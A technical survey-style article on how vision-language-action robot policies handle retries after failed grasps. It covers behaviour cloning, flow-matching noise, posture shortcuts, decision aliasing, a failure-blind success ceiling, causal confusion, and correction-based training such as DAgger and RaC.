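# How generalist robot policies retry after a failed attempt

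## What a retry is and how a generalist robot policy works

A generalist robot policy is one neural network that controls a robot through many tasks. Most such policies today are vision-language-action (VLA) policies, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. They sometimes fail at a step, for example when the gripper closes on air or a cup slips out of it. A retry is another attempt at the failed step within the same run of the task. Some VLA policies retry and others do not, depending on how they produce movements and what recordings they learned from.

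A robot stands at a table with a cup on it and a shelf above, and receives the instruction "put the cup on the shelf". The arm reaches down, but the gripper closes two centimetres to the left of the cup. This is one failed attempt at the grasping step. An episode is the whole run from the instruction to success, failure or the time limit, and it can include many attempts.

### What goes in and what comes out

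*π0* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2024) describes a VLA policy from the company Physical Intelligence. Much later work builds on its successors. At each decision, the network receives two or three camera images, the instruction, and the robot's joint angles, a measure of its own posture that roboticists call proprioception. It returns a batch of 50 movements, called an action chunk. At π0's top rate of 50 movements a second, one chunk covers one second of motion.

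Chunks make the motion smoother but delay any reaction to a mistake. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (Larchenko, Zarin and Karnatak, 2025) describes the policy that won the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a competition in simulated household tasks. The policy predicted 30 movements at a time. The robot carried out the first 26, usually compressed into 20 control steps (about two thirds of a second), before the next prediction used a new image. If the gripper closes beside the cup early in a chunk, the arm may already be rising when the network receives its first image of the empty gripper.

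### Learning from recordings of success

The basic training method is behaviour cloning. People carry out the task, usually by steering the robot remotely, and each recording, or demonstration, pairs what the cameras and joints registered at a given moment with the movements that came next. Training adjusts the network until its output for a recorded moment is close to the recorded movements. It uses no reward, so the network gets no credit for completing the task, such as putting a cup on a shelf. The amount of data varies widely. Yu and Qiu (2026), in *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101*, adapted several policies to a cheap tabletop arm with 100 demonstrations per task, while Black and colleagues pre-trained π0 on more than 10,000 hours of robot data before any such adaptation.

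A network that learns this way has good guidance only for situations the operators got into, and the recordings seldom show operators failing. In *FLARE*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to the expense of demonstrations, which keeps the collections small and biased towards successes. The recording procedure can also remove failures. For the BEHAVIOR data, which contain 10,000 demonstrations and over 1,200 hours, the collectors divided each task into steps. When an operator failed at a step, the simulation jumped back to the start of that step, and the final recording left out the failed attempt. Larchenko and colleagues found that policies trained on these recordings would close the gripper on empty air and then get stuck, because the data contained almost no examples of a robot reopening its gripper after a miss.

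Developers also deliberately choose smooth demonstrations. For the last stage of training, Black and colleagues want data that show one consistent, fluent way to do the task. According to *MEM* (Torne, Pertsch and colleagues, 2026), most demonstrations therefore include "pick up bowl" only once, followed by "place bowl in cabinet". A policy in use may need "pick up bowl" three times in a row, a sequence that rarely appears in its training data.

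Black and colleagues recognised this difficulty and proposed pre-training the policy on varied, lower-quality recordings, so that it learns corrections and recoveries, and then training it on polished recordings, so that it learns to perform tasks skilfully. They present this as an intuition, and it is plausible. But training in two stages makes the origin of a retry harder to trace, because a policy whose final training data contain no mistakes may still have seen thousands of them in pre-training.

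### Why two runs from the same image can differ

There are usually several good ways to grasp a cup. One operator might take it by the handle and another by the rim. A network that returns a single best guess tends towards an average of the two, which may be a poor grasp. Many current policies therefore draw their movements at random from a range of plausible ones.

π0 does this by flow matching. In training, the developers mix a demonstrated chunk with random noise, and the network learns the direction that leads from the noise back to the chunk. In use, generation starts from pure noise, and the network moves it towards a usable chunk in ten small steps:

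A ← A + 0.1 · v(A, o)

Here A is the chunk in progress, o is the observation (images, instruction and joint angles), and v is the direction the network returns. The starting noise differs at each decision, so the finished chunk differs even when o is the same.

Differences between chunks can decide whether an attempt succeeds. *Boltz-Flow* (2026) reports that, with the same observation and network, different noise samples produce chunks that vary substantially in their distance from the demonstrated movements. In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran a policy repeatedly from the same scene and got both successes and failures. They interpret this to mean that a policy able to do the task may still fail a run because of an unlucky noise sample. A slight difference in one chunk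 changes the image used to generate the next, and over a long task the runs diverge.

Other policies use no randomness. VLA-Adapter, one of the two policies in the *FoRe* experiments (Peng, Liao and colleagues, 2026), computes its movements directly from the input. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) replaces the fresh noise that some policies normally draw with one constant noise vector. In both cases the same input produces the same chunk, so a robot that has just missed may repeat nearly the same movements if its cameras show much the same scene as before.

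### What can follow the miss

After the gripper closes beside the cup, the arm may still rise, move to the shelf and open its empty gripper. In this kind of failure, called state mismatch, the policy continues as though the failed step had succeeded. Yu and Qiu use the term for one of their four categories of failure, and Peng and colleagues show a case in which the arm keeps moving toward the destination while the object stays on the table.

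Peng and colleagues suggest two causes that may explain this behaviour. The first is that in successful demonstrations the arm's posture nearly always matches the progress of the task. An arm at carrying height, for example, is nearly always holding something. A policy can therefore learn to rely on posture and neglect the image. After a miss, the raised arm resembles the transport phase of the demonstrations, and the policy gives transport movements a higher probability than a new approach to the cup. Zhao and colleagues describe a similar link between posture and progress, and call demonstrations "trajectory-monotonic", meaning that the arm always moves through the same narrow range of postures as the task advances. The second cause Peng and colleagues suggest is that the demonstrations contain too few examples of stopping and going back, so the policy may lack a useful response even when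 the failure is clearly visible.

In another continuation, the arm goes back down and the gripper closes in the same place. This is an identical retry, which repeats the strategy that just failed. *VLCP* (2026) reports that in failed runs, a policy called VLA-0 typically stalls or repeats its error after something goes wrong, for instance by grasping just behind the object again. This description covers only failed runs, so it gives little indication of how often VLA-0 recovers. If a robot keeps making identical retries without getting closer to completing the task, it is in a repetition loop. Part of the problem is decision aliasing, a term Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use in *Remember What Changes the Odds* for cases where two different histories look the same to the policy but call for different actions.

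An adapted retry changes the strategy in response to the failure. For the cup, the gripper would close two centimetres further to the right. Torne and colleagues give the example of grasping chopsticks on a table of unfamiliar height, where the gripper repeatedly closes too high or too low and the robot needs to change the height of its grasp. The two kinds of retry can perform very differently. In *MemBodied* (2026), a robot has to insert batteries the right way round, and after an unsuccessful test it can no longer see which way it has tried. A policy without memory made a median of four further attempts and completed the task in 8 of 20 such runs. A policy with memory usually needed one further attempt and succeeded in 20 of 23.

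The "because of" condition in this definition is hard to check by watching the robot. A policy that samples from noise may well grasp somewhere else the second time by luck. The failed attempt may also have nudged the cup, so that the same movement now works. Larchenko and colleagues remark that the randomness works surprisingly well when a robot has to keep searching for something, though it can also send the robot over the same area repeatedly. A second grasp that lands in a new place is therefore weak evidence of adaptation. Better evidence would be second attempts that consistently differ from first attempts in the direction that would correct the failure.

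Finally, the gripper may have knocked the cup over. If every cup in the demonstrations stood upright, repeating the old grasp is useless until someone or something sets the cup back on its base. Zhao and colleagues base their method on this distinction. The robot retries after errors that leave the objects in a workable state, and it uses a separate resetting skill after errors that don't, such as toppling a cup. How often a reset is needed depends on the objects. When a robot stacked two cubes, Zhao and colleagues found almost no errors that a retry couldn't fix. Some failures can't be recovered from at all. Larchenko and colleagues saw failed grasps after which the robot could no longer complete the task because of its limited reach.

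### A retry and a fresh start

Suppose a person now puts the cup back where it stood and restarts the robot. If the robot succeeds, it has done so in a new episode, which isn't evidence that it can retry. Yao and colleagues restored the scene before each run they compared, so their mixture of successes and failures shows how much the policy's behaviour varies, but not whether the policy can continue from the state a failure leaves behind. That state is often worse than the starting state, with the arm in an odd posture, the gripper shut and less time left.

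*VLCP* counts a grasp as failed if the hand is at the object and the gripper has closed but the object has not lifted. An episode counts as a recovery if the robot later secures and lifts that object before the episode ends. Of the 75 episodes in that analysis, 55 contained at least one failed grasp. A recovery does not guarantee that the task succeeds, since a robot can lift a cup on the second try and then drop it on the way to the shelf. Yu and Qiu count a trial as successful only if no person intervened or corrected anything by hand.

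*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) describes a borderline case, in which robots practise without a person resetting the scene after every try. The arm returns to its home position between attempts, which removes one of the difficulties of retrying mid-task. For each task, the paper separately estimates the chance of success straight after a failure at that task and the chance from a fresh start. The robot asks for a reset, which took a person 8.8 seconds, only when the expected gain is worth the interruption. The paper found no sign that an attempt after a failure was less likely to succeed than any other, but it had too few cases to rule out a moderate effect.

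### Three meanings of "emerge"

Developers and researchers like to say that retrying "emerges". The word covers at least three different claims.

The most ambitious claim is that retrying can appear even when the training data contains no failed attempts. Larchenko and colleagues make a claim of this kind. Their single-task models showed no recovery behaviour, but the same architecture trained on all 50 tasks showed a wide range of it, such as picking up fallen objects. They suspect that varied tasks expose the network to more situations, from which it can generalise. They acknowledge that their evidence is limited because they were trying to win a competition and ran few controlled comparisons. The behaviour most relevant to the cup, reopening the gripper after a miss, appeared without examples but was rare and hardly raised overall success. A hand-written rule that opened the gripper after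 a suspected miss roughly doubled success on selected tasks. They also started from the pre-trained weights of π0.5, a successor of π0, so only the competition's own data is certain to have contained no failures.

A policy may learn to retry from recordings in which a failed attempt is followed by a correction. Torne and colleagues deliberately collected such data. When the policy failed to pick up a chopstick, a person took over and demonstrated a corrected grasp. In another task, the demonstrators did not know at first which way a fridge door opened, so their recordings contained a wrong pull followed by a right one. If a policy trained on these recordings changes its grip after a miss, it is reproducing a pattern from its data. That is unsurprising, though it may be just as useful in a kitchen as retrying learned without such examples.

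The remaining claim is that a reward for finishing the task produces retrying. This is reinforcement learning, in which training makes movements more likely when they have led to a reward. No one needs to demonstrate a second grasp, provided that the policy sometimes tries one by chance and it leads to a reward. Peng and colleagues come close to this. They place a simulated arm where it would be just after a miss, let it try again several times, and reward the tries that end with the object securely lifted. But they chose the starting point and reward the lift rather than the finished task, so they are training the retry deliberately. In a purer case, the policy would be rewarded only once the cup was on the shelf, and it would learn to go back for the cup because doing so helps it get there.

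A video of a gripper going back for a cup would look the same under all three claims, and also if a hand-written rule outside the network had opened the gripper. The experiments, benchmarks and demonstrations that follow have to be checked against each claim separately, because evidence for one may not support the others.

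## Why a policy without memory either fails to retry or repeats itself

Most VLA policies have no memory, so their input doesn't record what the robot has already tried. After a missed grasp, such a policy can fail to retry or repeat the same grasp. Failing to retry usually comes from not using information in the current image, which shows, for example, that the cup is still on the table. The policy may repeat a grasp because the image doesn't necessarily show which grasp just failed.

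### How the arm's posture stands in for progress

Zhao and colleagues divide the state of the world into an environment state, sᵉ (the positions and condition of the objects), and a robot state, sʳ (the pose of the hand and whether the gripper is open). A camera image shows both. The two can vary separately, since a cup can stand on a table wherever the arm is, but they hardly do in demonstrations because operators have habits, such as always approaching the cup from the same side. As a result, the distribution of arm poses for a given arrangement of objects, P(sʳ | sᵉ, D), where D is the set of demonstrations, has low variance.

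Two rules then fit the recordings about equally well: "if the gripper holds the cup, go to the shelf" and "if the gripper is shut and the arm is at carrying height, go to the shelf". Behaviour cloning has little basis for choosing between them, because they prescribe the same movements at nearly every recorded moment. They prescribe different movements after a miss, when a policy that has learned the rule about the arm goes to the shelf as if it held the cup (a state mismatch). Zhao and colleagues call this lack of retrying paradoxical. It is odd because the cup stands where it stood at the start of the episode, and the same policy would probably reach for it if the arm were back in its starting position.

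In *When would Vision-Proprioception Policies Fail in Robotic Manipulation?*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) trace a network's reliance on the arm rather than the cup to how training proceeds. When a gripper closes, the camera image changes by a few pixels, while the measurement of the gripper's opening goes from one to zero. Training reduces error fastest by using this short, clean signal. Once the signal accounts for most of the movement, little error remains for the visual part of the network to learn from.

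The experimenters tested this in a simulated assembly task. While a vision-only policy ran the task, they replaced its movements for ten time steps with those of a policy that also received the arm's posture. The swap made little difference while the arm was moving steadily, but it noticeably hurt performance where the motion had to change, such as when the robot had to locate the base of the assembly. The moment after a grasp is one such point, since the arm must either lift or reopen. Overall, the policies with posture did 15.8% worse than those with vision alone. Most of these policies were small networks trained for one task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to a large VLA policy.

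*ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a real-robot test that is closer to the cup example. As π0 tried to pick up a cup, the experimenters made the gripper close too early, near the cup but not holding it. The joint readings then resembled those after a successful grasp, while the cameras showed that the gripper wasn't holding the cup. The robot went on to the goal in 46 of 50 trials and went back to the cup in 4. When the experimenters set the joint readings to zero, it went on in 17 trials and went back in 33. This is good evidence that posture was driving the behaviour. The 17 remaining cases may have a related cause, since the cameras still showed the closed gripper.

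Leaving posture out altogether is a poor remedy, because zeroing the readings in the same experiment cut success in undisturbed runs from 70% to 40%. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) reports an even larger effect on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks. The experimenters took failed runs of a policy without joint readings, restored the simulation to just before the grasp or to the grasp itself, and let different policies continue. The full policy rescued 94.4% of runs restarted before the grasp and 91.7% of those restarted at the grasp, while the policy without joint readings rescued 5.6%. These results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who looked at what happened after the grasp, because posture helps a robot complete an approach but can also mislead it about whether the approach worked.

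Instead of retrying, a policy may get stuck or move on too early. *To Err is Robotic* (2024) describes a simulated arm that misses its grasp and then hovers above the object with its gripper closed. In robot logs from *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy could remain in an inconsistent state after a failed grasp until time ran out. That policy also predicts its next subtask in words, and when the task was to switch on a radio, its prediction changed from pickup to placement too early.

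None of these failures strictly requires memory to fix. A policy that judged progress by the state of the cup would go back for it, and Zhao and colleagues pursue this by training a memoryless policy to continue the task from many displaced arm poses. But if the cup looks the same when the policy returns to it, the policy has no basis for doing anything different the second time.

### When the picture hides the history

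Liu and colleagues illustrate decision aliasing with a robot at its resting position beside a button. The camera image may be the same before the robot has pressed the button, after a failed press and after a successful one. The robot should press the button in the first case, press it in another way in the second, and move on to the next step in the third. They write the input these histories share as (o, m, l), where o is the current observation, m is the policy's memory, and l is the instruction. A memoryless policy has an empty m, but aliasing can also occur in a policy with memory if the memory leaves out the event that matters.

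This problem predates VLA policies. *Non-Markov Policies to Reduce Sequential Failures in Robot Bin Picking* (Sanders, Danielczuk et al., 2020) studies a system that empties bins with a suction cup and a two-jawed gripper, choosing each grasp from a single depth image. Porous fabric looks like a good target for suction because a depth camera can't detect the pores, but the cup can't form a seal on it. After the failed lift, the bin often looks the same as before, so the system computes the same grasp again. In one set of simulated objects, the median run of consecutive failures was 20, the point at which the experimenters stopped a trial.

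Their best remedy was a simple rule. After a failure, the robot tried the other gripper near the same spot, and if that failed too, it ruled out a small circle around the spot for both grippers. On a real robot with twelve difficult objects, successful picks rose from 81.4 to 168.3 an hour. This estimate uses twelve seconds for every attempt, so the whole gain comes from a smaller share of failed attempts.

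### The failure-blind ceiling

Liu and colleagues prove a limit on what a policy can achieve when its input contains no record of failed attempts. In their setup, a task has N consecutive steps. Each step has two possible strategies, A and B, such as pulling or pushing a door, and only one of them works. In advance, the policy can determine only that the likelier strategy works with probability ρ. The policy is deterministic, so the same input always produces the same choice. After a failed attempt, its entire input at the next choice is the same as before.

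Take a single step. The policy receives its input and picks a strategy. If the strategy is right, the robot can complete the step. If it is wrong, the attempt fails, the input comes back unchanged, and the policy picks the same strategy again, however often it tries. The robot can therefore complete the step only if the first choice was right, which has a probability of at most ρ. The correct strategies are independent from step to step, so success at earlier steps doesn't improve this chance. Multiplying over all the steps gives

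P(success) ≤ ρᴺ

If the default strategy is right with probability ρ = 0.8 at each of N = 10 steps, the success rate cannot exceed 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The policy therefore fails about nine tasks in ten, even with extra time. Remembering one fact per step, that the default has failed, removes this ceiling. If the right strategy always works when tried, a policy that switches after a failure completes every task, averaging only 12 attempts across the ten steps.

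The proof depends on five assumptions, which hold to different degrees on real robots:

- The policy is deterministic. Policies that sample from fresh noise break this assumption, while VLA-Adapter and policies with a constant noise vector satisfy it.
- Failure leaves the input unchanged. A failed grasp often nudges the object, and the arm may not return to quite the same place, so this rarely holds exactly. But a slightly different image may still lead to nearly the same grasp. In bin picking, similar images were enough to keep the system repeating itself.
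- Only the right strategy can succeed. Many real strategies work some of the time, and a grasp slightly off centre may hold on the third try.
- The policy has no advance information about which strategy is right. A camera can often see a hinge or a handle, which raises the chance of a correct first choice.
- The steps are independent. If the table is lower than any in the training data, all ten grasps may be too high for the same reason. In the extreme case where one hidden fact decides every step, the ceiling is ρ instead of ρᴺ, or 0.8 instead of 0.11.

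So the figure of 0.11 isn't a forecast for any actual robot. The proof is most useful for showing that a policy can retry differently only if its input changes after a failure or it can choose a different action from the same input.

### What a random policy gains from trying again

A policy that draws its movements at random can choose differently from the same input. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the attempts before it. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of at least one success is

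1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p = 0.3, the chance of at least one success is 0.66 after three attempts and 0.97 after ten, so a mediocre policy would become reliable just by retrying.

But that result depends heavily on the independence assumption. Suppose instead that there are two equally common kinds of scene. In one kind each attempt succeeds with probability 0.6, and in the other the policy's grasp can't work, so p = 0. The average success rate of a first attempt is still 0.3, but the success rate after three attempts is 0.5 × (1 − 0.4³), or about 0.47, and no number of attempts can raise it above 0.5.

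| Attempts allowed | p = 0.3 in every scene | p = 0.6 in half the scenes, 0 in the rest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.50 |

The same thing happens in milder form whenever p differs between scenes. The chance of succeeding within two or more attempts is lower than the formula gives for the average p, because failures are concentrated in the hard scenes. The first-attempt success rate is therefore a poor guide to how much retrying will help, and the success rates of later attempts are a better one. If p is 0.3 everywhere, a second attempt after a failure succeeds 30% of the time, and so does a third. With the two kinds of scene, the rate falls to 17% for the second attempt and 8% for the third, since most of the robots still trying are in scenes where they can't succeed.

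Both kinds of scene exist in practice. Yao and colleagues got mixed results from identical starts, so p lies between zero and one for some scenes. For porous fabric under a suction cup, p is close to zero. It may also be close to zero for the chopsticks on a table of unfamiliar height, if every grasp the policy is likely to sample closes too high.

*Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* (Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues, 2021) uses a guessing game to study how random a memoryless policy should be. An agent sees a picture of a piece of clothing and guesses its category until it is right, losing a point for each wrong guess. An agent trained by a standard reinforcement learning method gives the same answer every time, so on an unfamiliar picture it is either right at once or wrong for the rest of the episode. The best strategy is to start with the most likely label and never repeat a failed one,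 but this requires the agent to remember its guesses. If it can't, the best strategy is to guess at random, choosing each label with a probability proportional to the square root of its chance of being right.

When a step's default strategy is right with probability 0.8, the square-root rule chooses the default two thirds of the time. It needs 1.8 attempts on average, against 1.2 for elimination. It always succeeds eventually, whereas a deterministic policy never succeeds in one case out of five. Randomness is a fairly good substitute for memory in this small example, provided that the policy has a reasonable chance of choosing the alternative strategy.

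Choosing the right amount of randomness is hard. Ghosh and colleagues prove that general-purpose methods of adding randomness can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because the amount has to match the policy's uncertainty. The noise in a VLA policy instead reproduces the variety in the demonstrations. If every operator grasped at about the same height, the policy's samples will cluster around that height even when it is wrong for the current table, and drawing more samples will only produce more versions of the same strategy.

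The guessing game also extends the idea of aliasing to cases where nothing is hidden. The picture fully determines the category, but the agent has seen too few pictures to classify this one correctly, so it learns something from each wrong guess that it could not work out from the picture. Similarly, a robot can see a cup's unusual rim clearly and still need a failed first grasp to discover that the rim is slippery.

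Retrying therefore helps only to the extent that failures are due to chance or the strategy changes between attempts. If the noise produced a clumsy action chunk, sampling again may be enough. If the strategy is wrong, the robot needs a different one, which it may get from a wide enough spread of samples, a visible change in the scene or a record of what failed. In the battery test in *MemBodied*, the memoryless π0 needed more attempts than the policy with memory and still finished less often, although the two policies got both batteries in about equally often (20 and 23 of 50 runs). This suggests that the gap came from the choice made after the unsuccessful test, though dropped batteries were a common failure for both.

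### Why adding history can backfire

For a long time, researchers who tried the obvious remedy, giving the policy its recent past as input, often found that it made imitation worse. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the best-known explanation. It describes a network that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The network's camera view includes a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. The light predicts braking almost perfectly in the recordings, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. On the road it fails to brake for a pedestrian, because the light comes on only after someone has braked. The same network drives well with the dashboard covered. The network that sees the light has mistaken an effect of the driver's action for its cause, an error called causal confusion.

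A record of past movements can mislead a policy. Movements are smooth, so the last one predicts the next well, and a policy can match the recordings closely by continuing whatever it was doing. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. De Haan and colleagues tested for it by adding the previous action to the input in several simulated control tasks and video games. In Pong, the network given the previous action predicted held-out recordings better but played worse. They also cite an earlier simulated driving experiment, in which a policy that knew the car's past path made better predictions than one that didn't. However, it covered little more than half the distance and had about twice as many collisions, although the number of collisions varied widely.

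Copying would be particularly unhelpful for a robot that has just missed a cup. Its latest movements were to close the gripper and begin to lift, and in the demonstrations the robot nearly always goes on to carry the cup to the shelf. History could therefore strengthen the robot's habit of carrying on instead of retrying. The arm's posture poses much the same risk even without a history, because it also results from earlier movements. Lu and colleagues note that earlier work on Octo, a generalist robot policy, attributed the poor results of adding posture as an input to causal confusion.

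De Haan and colleagues' solution is to train one network to work with any subset of its inputs, then find out which inputs to trust by running the network or by asking an expert what to do in selected situations. Other researchers penalise copying during training. Torne and colleagues did neither. Their policy receives several past images and joint readings, and it matched the memoryless version on dexterous tasks that don't need memory. They attribute this largely to varied pre-training data, which include good and bad episodes, different speeds and control rates, and internet videos. This reasoning is sound because, if a recorded movement is sometimes followed by more of the same and sometimes by a correction, copying is no longer a reliable way to predict the next movement.

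But the experiment doesn't isolate that explanation. Torne and colleagues also trained a version that received its memory only in the final stage of training, and it used the memory noticeably less well, even though it started from a network that had seen the same varied robot data. This shows that a policy benefits from having its memory during the varied training, but not how much variety is needed to prevent copying or which kind matters most.

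Torne and colleagues found that a plain log of past subtasks worked badly because failures produced repeated entries, which were so unlike the demonstrations. Their written memory therefore doesn't change until the robot has picked up the bowl. With this memory alone, the policy would have no record of a failed grasp, as Liu and colleagues' proof assumes. Only the short history of past images shows the failed grasp, and the policy learned to use that history from the recorded corrections.

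## Experiments that train on human corrections

Torne and colleagues' policy learned to adjust its grasp from recordings in which a person took over after a miss. Roboticists first collected corrections to solve a more general problem with behaviour cloning. A cloned policy's movements determine which situations it faces next, so a small error puts the hand somewhere slightly unfamiliar, where another error is more likely. Within seconds the arm may be in a position that no demonstration contains.

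### DAgger and its error bound

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed letting the learner get into trouble and then asking the teacher what to do there. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The teacher carries out the task, and a first policy learns to imitate the recordings.
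2. The current policy runs the task, which takes it into states the teacher may never have visited. In early rounds the teacher can control a random share of the steps, so that a poor policy doesn't spend the whole run in irrelevant states.
3. For every state in the run, the teacher supplies the action that would have been right.
4. The algorithm adds these pairs of states and actions to all the earlier data and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
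5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the developers keep the policy that does best in validation.

Ross and colleagues compare the guarantees for the two methods. Let T be the number of steps in a run, and let J be the expected total cost of a run in which each step costs between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that a cloned policy chooses a different action from the teacher's in a state the teacher visits. For plain cloning,

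J(policy) ≤ J(teacher) + T²ε

The square arises because the policy has T opportunities for a first mistake, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps. For DAgger, after enough rounds, at least one of the policies satisfies

J(policy) ≤ J(teacher) + uTε′ + a constant

ε′ is the lowest error that any single policy could achieve on the states the learners visited. The factor u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the teacher controls the rest of the run. With T = 100, u = 3 and an error of 0.001 for both methods, the error term is 10 for cloning and 0.3 for DAgger.

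The comparison slightly overstates DAgger's advantage, because ε′ may be larger than ε when one policy has to fit a wider range of states. The size of u matters more, since the theory predicts a large benefit from corrections only where recovery is possible. If the teacher can undo a mistake within a few steps, such as nudging a cup, u is small. If the cup has rolled off the table, u can be as large as T, and the advantage disappears.

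Labelling every state works better in a computer game than on a robot. A person who only supplies labels has to choose each movement without feeling its effect. If control switches at random between the person and the policy, the robot seems to respond sluggishly, and the labels get worse. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore lets the person decide when to take over ("HG" stands for "human-gated"). The policy runs until the person judges that it has entered an unsafe state. The person then steers the robot back to safety without interruption and returns control. Only the actions from the takeover enter the training data.

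Kelly and colleagues tested this on a car that had to weave between stationary cars. All methods started from a policy cloned from 10,000 human-labelled moments, then added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than either DAgger or plain cloning, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, when the policy had most of the control. However, DAgger's proof doesn't directly cover HG-DAgger, the human-gated version, because the proof requires the teacher's action in every state the policy visits, and a takeover supplies actions only from the moment the person steps in.

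### RaC: going back before going on

When a robot putting a shirt on a hanger misses the collar, an operator who takes over the arm can either work the hanger in from its awkward position or pull it back and start the insertion again. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), whose name refers to recovery and correction, builds its method on this choice. It defines a recovery segment as one that ends in a state like those from earlier in the demonstrations, and a correction segment as one that ends in a state like those from later.

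Hu and colleagues require an operator who takes over to first return the robot to a familiar state and then complete the current step. The episode then ends, even if the task has more steps.

They have the operator move the robot back first because far more positions work as a starting point for inserting a hanger than count as a successful insertion. Moving back therefore needs less precision, and a policy should be able to learn it from fewer examples. Once back, the policy can also use what it learned from ordinary demonstrations. If the operator instead continues from the awkward position, they are teaching a new skill for an unfamiliar state, and the policy must master that skill before it helps. The second rule keeps the data relevant. If the robot carried on after the operator's help, it would reach later steps from states that the policy and the operator had produced together, which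 may differ from those the policy reaches alone.

Training uses the original full demonstrations, the operator's part of each intervention, and runs in which the policy completed the whole task without help. It leaves out the policy's movements before a takeover. The training method is still behaviour cloning, so any gain comes from the data. The policy generates action chunks by flow matching, as π0 does, but it isn't a VLA policy because it receives no instruction.

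In the three real-world tasks, a robot uses two arms to hang up a shirt, snap an airtight lid onto a container, or pack a burger into a takeaway box. Hu and colleagues tested each policy 60 times per task from varied starting positions, and added a simulated assembly task with 100 trials. After six rounds of interventions and five hours of data in total, the robot hung up the shirt in 47 of 60 trials (78.3%). With so few trials, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 66% to 87%. The *RaC* project page shows an uncut recording with 48 successes in 60 trials.

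The best-known claim about RaC, that it needs a tenth of the data, depends on results from other groups. ALOHA Unleashed, an earlier system, hung up shirts in 75% of trials after training on 5,345 demonstrations, which Hu and colleagues convert to 89 hours by assuming a minute each. They also estimate, by measuring a diagram, that GR-3, a VLA policy trained with 116 hours of shirt-hanging demonstrations, succeeded about 64% of the time. GR-3's robot also had to turn its base towards the rack. In a fairer comparison on Hu and colleagues' own robot, RaC was at least twice as data-efficient as ordinary demonstrations, though they had the resources to test this only on shirt hanging. RaC also consistently outperformed HG-DAgger-style takeovers.

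The simulated task gives some indication of why. Operators without a rule about going back mostly pushed forward, so their data contained three to ten frames of correction for every frame of recovery. With the rule, it contained only one to two. Ending the episode after each intervention improved results even without the rule.

RaC's policy sees only the current images and robot state. When the hanger returns to a familiar position, the policy has no record of the failed insertion, so its next attempt comes from much the same range of movements. Hu and colleagues argue that the chance of never succeeding falls exponentially with the number of retries, but this holds only if the attempts are roughly independent. The method therefore suits insertions that fail by chance.

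### Do more retries cause more success?

Hu and colleagues also report that success rises with the number of recovery manoeuvres. For each round of training, they counted the recoveries in each test run that completed the whole task, and found a strong linear correlation between the average count and that round's success rate. They compare this to language models that answer better when they reason for longer.

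Each point in this comparison is a different policy. The later policies learned from more recoveries but also from more corrections, so both numbers could rise without one causing the other. The count excludes failed runs, so it can't show whether recoveries are more common in successful ones.

A simple model of one step helps to separate the explanations. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p. After a failed attempt, the robot goes back and tries again with probability r, and otherwise the run fails. Let q = (1 − p)r, the chance that an attempt fails and leads to another. The success rate S and the average number of retries in successful runs M are then

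S = p / (1 − q) and M = q / (1 − q), so S = p(1 + M)

If training only makes the robot more likely to retry after a failure (r), the chance that each attempt succeeds (p) stays fixed and the success rate rises linearly with the average number of retries, as Hu and colleagues observed. If training only improves the attempts themselves, the success rate rises while retries fall, because more runs succeed on the first attempt. With r fixed at 0.8, raising p from 0.4 to 0.7 lifts the success rate from 77% to 92% and cuts the average number of retries from 0.92 to 0.32.

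The reported correlation is therefore evidence that the policies didn't only get better at first attempts. It doesn't show how much of the improvement came from retrying, because p and r probably both rose, and a robot that backs away when nothing is wrong would also increase the count. Reporting first-attempt success for each round and testing the final policy with a limit on retries would help estimate how much retrying contributed.

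Longer episodes are another possible explanation, since extra time gives a policy more chances both to recover and to succeed. In the simulated task, successful RaC runs were the longest on average, and successful runs by policies trained only on demonstrations had the shortest median length. But recoveries take time, so this difference would appear whatever caused the successes. In one long run by a policy trained only on demonstrations, however, the arms kept pressing without backing off until the part went in, so extra time can occasionally bring success without a recovery.

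*If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) comes closer to a causal test because it leaves the policy's training unchanged. It adds a small network that predicts likely failures. When the network predicts one, the arm retraces its recent movement and the same policy tries again. In simulation, this turned a meaningful fraction of failures into successes, with the largest benefit where the policy failed most often. Better training can't explain that gain, so it is good evidence that going back and retrying can itself produce successes. The method doesn't put objects back where they were, and it may not help when the robot needs a new strategy.

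### Corrections against the same amount of ordinary data

Corrections might help simply because they are more data. Several experiments from 2026 check this by comparing them with additional successful recordings.

The clearest result comes from *DreamVLA* (2026), in which a simulated humanoid robot performed four tasks. A policy trained on 200 recordings succeeded in 0%, 51%, 59% and 0% of runs. Three rounds of corrections using DAgger brought the total to 800 recordings and raised the rates to 54%, 60%, 69% and 18%. A control policy trained on 800 successful recordings without corrections reached 0%, 54%, 57% and 0%, so quadrupling the number of successes did not help on the two tasks where the original policy always failed. However, the corrections seem to have come from another controller in the simulation, which could act more consistently than a person.

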